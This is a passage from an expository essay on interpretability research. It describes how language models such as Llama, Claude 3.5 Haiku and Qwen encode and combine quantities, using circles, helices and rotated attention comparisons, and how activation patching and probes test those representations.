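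*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) tested whether Llama 3.1 8B works this way. It asked the model which month, weekday or hour comes a given number of steps after another, with offsets of up to two full cycles, and compared these questions with ordinary sums such as "6+8=". In the table, the sum is the starting item's number plus the offset, counting January and Monday as 1.

| Task | Accuracy, offsets up to one cycle | Accuracy, sum within the first cycle | Accuracy, sum beyond the first cycle |
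|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 82% | 100% | 55% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 95% | 65% |
| Hours | 97% | 100% | 61% |

The last two columns include all offsets. The errors are some evidence that the model does not rotate around a circle to add months. On a circle, going from December to January is the same step as going from March to April, so a model that rotated would have no special difficulty with the end of the year. Larger offsets may be harder for other reasons, but that does not fully explain the errors, since the model was always right about months when the sum was 12 or less and only 68% accurate when it was between 13 and 24.

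Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find where the model combines the two inputs. They searched at the last token of the question for separate subspaces encoding the starting item, the offset and the answer. Just before the feed-forward block of layer 18, patching either input had the predicted effect more than 95% of the time. Just after the block, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, while patching the answer worked almost every time. Ordinary addition showed a similar pattern. For months, each subspace needed only eight dimensions.

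Probes did not reliably find the circle of months at this step. They found it at the month's name in the question, but at the last token they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25. The probes searched only the five directions with the most variance, so they could have missed a small circle at layer 18. Patching between tasks provides stronger evidence.

Feucht and colleagues first patched activations from addition into the other tasks. For example, they ran the model on "6+8=" and copied the part of the activation that encodes the answer into a question about months. If the model were using numbers at this point, later layers would treat the patched activation as month 14 and answer "February". At layer 18, the model gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time in all three tasks. For months, it did so about as often as it answers correctly without patching.

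They then patched in the other direction. Copying from "six months after August" into an addition prompt should produce 14 (6 + 8). Patches from months produced the predicted sum more than 60% of the time, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114. The patches never produced the name of a month. Questions with the same answer also produced different numbers. For example, sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March and would share a position on a circle of 12 months, but after patching, one gave 3 and the other gave 15.

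The same test can be used to find the source of many errors. The model gets "twenty months after October" wrong, but patching from this question into an addition prompt can reveal the correct sum, 30. For the months questions the model got wrong, patching recovered the correct sum in 63% of attempts. In those cases, the model could add but failed to convert the sum into a month.

### The circles that carry the sum

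The model does not add along the circle of months, but it does use circles to add. *Arithmetic in the Wild* builds here on earlier work by Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, who studied sums of numbers up to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They proposed that the activation for a number *a* lies on a generalized helix:

helix(a) = C [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), cos(2πa/T₂), sin(2πa/T₂), …]

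The matrix C places these terms in activation space. The first term is a number line, and each pair of cosine and sine terms is a circle that the numbers go around once every T steps, where T is 2, 5, 10 or 100. Adding a number then rotates a point around each circle, like the hand of a clock.

| Period | Angle for 6 | Angle for 8 | Sum of the angles | Angle for 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0° |
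| 5 | 72° | 216° | 288° | 288° |
| 10 | 216° | 288° | 504°, or 144° | 144° |
| 100 | 21.6° | 28.8° | 50.4° | 50.4° |

The circle with period 100 gives every number from 0 to 99 its own angle, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a little noise could make them hard to tell apart. The circle with period 2 puts neighbouring numbers on opposite sides. Together, the circles work somewhat like the digits of a number, with some showing its rough size and others separating it from its neighbours.

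Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J uses this structure by replacing the activation for a number with its closest fitted approximation and measuring how much this raised the score of the correct sum. The real activation raised it by 8.34, the helix by 7.21, the same number of principal components by 6.13, and a polynomial fit by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no comparable effect. These results are good evidence that GPT-J uses the circles when it adds, but the helix does not explain everything the model does with numbers. Principal components did better than the helix for dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving a simple equation.

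In GPT-J, attention heads copy the two inputs to the last token, layers 14 to 18 construct the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. How the model constructs the new helix is less clear. A standard identity would do it:

cos(a + b) = cos(a) cos(b) − sin(a) sin(b)

This requires multiplying one input by the other. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspected that models do something like this, but could not isolate the step.

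Feucht and colleagues found more detail in Llama, where each feed-forward unit multiplies two weighted sums after passing one of them through a smooth threshold. They measured how much of each unit's output at layer 18 lies in the subspace for the answer, and found 28 units, about 0.2% of the layer, that contribute strongly to it. Setting these units to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the layer's other units to zero reduced it only to 86%. Almost all the units that mattered for months, weekdays and hours were among the same 28.

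The units form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. In questions about hours, one of the weighted sums in a period-5 unit responds to starting times that are multiples of five, such as 15:00. The other responds to offsets that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 5, such as six hours, so the product of the two sums is large when both conditions hold. About 17 of the 28 units divide the inputs between their weighted sums in this way. Each unit adds a vector in the plane of its circle, and together the vectors for one period point to the angle for the sum of the two inputs. Removing just the two period-2 units made the model more likely to choose a neighbouring answer, such as the month before or after the correct one.

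A unit like the period-5 one resembles an entry in a small addition table. With period 5, there are only 25 pairs of remainders, so the model could cover them with a few graded responses instead of a general rule for rotation. But the results of these small tables are angles on circles, and later layers use those angles. Feucht and colleagues showed this by training probes for the circles on ordinary addition and using them to steer the other tasks. In "four months after March", for example, they changed the angles for 7 to those for 6 to try to change the answer from July to June. This shifted probability to the intended answers in all the tasks. However, they had to make the circles ten times their normal size, which suggests that the circles alone don't determine what later layers do.

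In this study, the model therefore uses the circles for numbers when it adds, and bypasses the circle of months. The month circle could still have other uses. Feucht and colleagues did not study how the model converts a sum of 14 into February, and the answer's circle appears at the last token only after the addition. Wurgaft and colleagues steered the weekday circle at layer 28, so their results concern the stage after the addition. The model might also use the month circle to count backwards or to work out how far apart two months are.

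### Comparing two counts by rotating them

A language model can predict line breaks in ordinary text by comparing two positions directly. Lines in emails and old documents often have a maximum width, so the model has to estimate how many characters remain in the line and whether the next word will fit, although its input consists of tokens and contains no visual layout. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

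A linear probe predicted the number of characters so far in the line with an R² of 0.985, but the average activations for counts from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve rather than a straight line. Six dimensions captured 95% of the curve's variance. Activations at newline tokens contained a similar curve for the width of the previous line.

Some attention heads compare the two curves. A head's matrix Q transforms the activation at the current token, which contains the character count, and its matrix K transforms the activation at the newline, which contains the line width. In the residual stream, the cosine similarity between the directions for a count and a width reaches a maximum of only about 0.25, when the two numbers are equal. After the head's transformation, the similarity is close to 1 when the count is slightly less than the width. The head therefore attends strongly to the newline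 when the line is nearly full.

A simplified version with a single circle shows how this works. Suppose each character corresponds to 6 degrees, lines are shorter than 60 characters, and the head rotates the count forward by 8 characters before comparing it with the width. Their dot product is

cos(6° × (width − count − 8))

With a width of 50 and a count of 42, the dot product is cos 0°, or 1. With a count of 32, it is cos 60°, or 0.5. A width of 30 and a count of 22 also gives 1, because the dot product depends only on the difference between width and count. On a straight number line, it would instead be the count multiplied by the width, as it was with latitudes.

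One such head can't determine exactly how many characters remain. In the simplified version, 5 and 11 remaining characters give the same dot product, because both are 3 away from 8. Claude uses several heads with different rotations, and their combined output can separate distances that give the same dot product in one head.

The last step, determining whether the next word fits on the line, is simpler. In late layers, the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word vary along nearly perpendicular directions, so a weighted sum can subtract one from the other. On real text, this subtraction separated places with and without a line break with a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

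Gurnee and colleagues also removed the subspace for the character count, which made the model much worse at predicting line breaks but hardly affected its predictions of other tokens. In one prompt, the model was 42 characters into a 50-character line, and the next word, "aluminum", did not fit. Replacing the representation of the count with the average representation for another count could change whether the model broke the line, even when the edit was limited to six dimensions.

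This is the best example so far of a model exploiting a relation between activations. The two activations occur in the same prompt, the head's weights make its attention depend on the difference between the quantities they encode, and the model needs that difference to succeed. It therefore comes close to structural representation in Shea's sense. The dispute over whether language models represent words or the world doesn't arise here, because line width is a property of the text.

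Bassi and Tomar looked for similar rotations in three smaller open models, using bracket nesting depth, Python indentation, position in tables and number size. For each head, they compared the distances between average activations before and after multiplying by Q. In Qwen3-4B, some heads rearranged the activations for indentation considerably but kept the levels in order. Heads that rearranged the activations for number size did not keep the sizes in order. Heads in the two Gemma models rearranged both sets of activations much less.

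These measurements show what a head's weights would do to a set of averages, but not whether the head depends on the result. Bassi and Tomar also patched the three main directions for each quantity, which reduced a probe's accuracy at least 28 times as much as patching random directions. They acknowledge that this tests where the information is, not whether the model's behaviour depends on it. The study is evidence that curves and rotations exist outside line breaking, but it does not support premise 5.

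### A straight line within a curve

A model can also use only part of a curved arrangement. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B to name the larger of two numbers. In the model's middle layers, activations for the numbers lay along a curve, but patching the activations at the first number along a single direction changed the model's choice as predicted in 94% of held-out cases.

An attention head copies information about the first number to the second number's token, where the two numbers vary along nearly perpendicular directions. A straight line in the plane of these directions separates cases where the first number is larger from cases where the second is, but the model takes several steps to compare them. In the next feed-forward block, some units respond to a particular range of numbers, and others compare the two numbers within such a range. Units in the following layer combine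 these results into a comparison that works over the whole range.

This process yields the position of the larger number rather than its value. When the Qwen researchers copied activations from a prompt with 60 and 10 into one with 3 and 10, the model answered 3. The copied activations encoded that the first number was larger, and the model then looked up that number. The researchers note that patching shows these directions are sufficient to change the answer, but not that they are always necessary.

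Comparing two numbers requires only their order, but the small model trained by Hindupur, Fel and Ba used the rest of the curve to name numbers. The model has to find the largest number and then name it. One direction determined which number it selected, and the remaining dimensions determined which number it named. The first direction accounted for 70% of the variance among the number vectors. Patching it from a larger number made the model keep selecting the old number for longer, at 40% of the relevant positions, but almost never changed the name it gave. Patching the other dimensions changed the name at 92% of positions and rarely affected the selection.

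The dominant direction for order disappeared when Hindupur, Fel and Ba replaced the attention head's dot product with a comparison based on distance. The same task can therefore produce different arrangements, depending on how the component that reads them works. This was a small model built for one task, so the result does not show how common the effect is in large models.

### Adding a vector to find a capital

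The oldest claim about using relations between vectors concerns analogies. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) reported that Paris − France + Italy = Rome in a model with one fixed vector per word. Researchers did this arithmetic themselves, so the result did not show that any model performs it.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, looked for the same operation inside GPT2-Medium. When the model answers a question about the capital of Poland, its activation at layer 18 points most strongly to the word "Poland". The feed-forward block of layer 19 then adds a vector, after which the activation points to "Warsaw". To test whether this vector means something like "capital of", they used it in a prompt unrelated to capitals, a repeated pattern of words such as "table mug free China". When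 the model was about to repeat "China", they replaced the outputs of several feed-forward blocks with the vector, and the model's top prediction became "Beijing".

Across many countries, the typical rank of the correct capital improved from about 10th to 3rd, but the capital became the top prediction only 21.3% of the time. In about 37% of cases, the vector had no real effect. Merullo and colleagues suspect that the model did not strongly associate some of the less common countries with their capitals. The same method made the correct word the top prediction 53.5% of the time for capitalizing a word and 7.8% for putting a verb in the past tense. In GPT-J, a larger model, the effect was strong for capitalizing words but weaker for naming capitals and forming the past tense. The method worked only for relations that pair each item with exactly one other.

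When the method works, it shows that the model can get from any country to its capital by adding roughly the same offset. But this does not require any part of the model to compare two activations. Adding a direction for "capital city" to an activation for "China" would favour a word associated with both, such as "Beijing", so the parallel offsets could result from adding these two features. The experiment also replaced several blocks at once in an artificial prompt, so it is weaker evidence for how the model normally recalls capitals than the neuron-level results are for how it does addition.

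### Layouts learned from the prompt

All of these arrangements come from training, but a prompt can also define a new one, which makes it easier to rule out explanations based on word statistics. David and Fomin (2026), in *Context Is King*, told models that the only valid order of the weekdays was a scrambled one, such as an order beginning with Wednesday and Monday. They recorded activations at the end of a question, just before the answer. In the largest Gemma model they used, distances between the average activations for the days had a rank correlation of 0.87 with distances in the new order and −0.03 with distances in the normal calendar. Activations at the day's name still followed the calendar order. When they described the days as a tree instead, the activations grouped days by their level in the tree. Some smaller models kept the calendar order or formed no clear arrangement.

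The model's candidate answers can't fully explain the arrangement. They might explain it for the questions that asked for the next day in the new order, but the arrangement also appeared when the prompt merely mentioned a day or asked for a short story.

To test whether models use the arrangement, David and Fomin replaced the activation for one day with that for another. The largest models then named the day that follows the substitute in the new order. This shows that the models use information about which day the question mentions and that they follow the stated order. However, the patch only swaps one day for another, so a model that looked up the next day in a list, without using the arrangement, would give the same answer.

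Models seem to have more trouble using a layout that they learn from examples in the prompt. In the task studied by *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), the prompt is a long series of unrelated words. Each word has a place on a hidden grid, and each step in the series moves to a neighbouring place. As the series gets longer, the activations for the words increasingly resemble the grid. But models often fail when the prompt then requires them to use the grid to predict a valid next word. A grid-like plot of the activations therefore doesn't show that the model can use the grid, even for a slightly different task.

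### Offsets, angles and distances

Interventions support different relations in different tasks, and for layouts learned from the prompt they do not yet identify one.

| Task | Relation that affects processing | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers, months, weekdays or hours | Angle on circles for numbers | Strong, though the exact rotation step is unclear |
| Detecting the end of a line | Angle between a count and a width, after a rotation | Strong, from both weights and interventions |
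| Deciding whether a word fits | Difference between two quantities, with its sign | Moderate |
| Finding the larger of two numbers | Order along two directions | Strong for sufficiency |
| Naming a capital | Fixed offset | Moderate in one model, with many failures |
| Following an order stated in the prompt | Not established | Patches changed items, not relations |

None of these cases shows that a model responds to the ordinary distance between two whole activations, which is what people tend to look at in a plot of a map or circle. This fits the architecture, since attention heads use dot products and feed-forward units start from weighted sums. The line-breaking heads come closest, because their response peaks at a particular difference between two quantities and falls as the difference moves away from that value. But they respond to this difference only after the query and key matrices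 have selected a few dimensions and rotated them.

Most of the interventions also change one quantity at a time. Researchers could instead shift two values together in the line-breaking task, as suggested earlier for the latitudes of Oslo and Cairo. If the heads respond to the difference between character count and line width, raising both encoded values by ten characters should leave their estimate of the remaining space unchanged.

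*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) used a similar strategy to separate the order in which a prompt mentions facts from their distance in tokens to the question. The two usually go together, because facts mentioned later are also closer to the question. The study edited activations to make the model answer about a different fact, in prompts where order and distance predicted different facts. The models chose the fact predicted by order more often than the one predicted by distance, by 72 percentage points in a Qwen model, 59 in Gemma and 28 in Llama. A probe could have found either relation in the activations, but the edits showed that the models relied more on order when answering.
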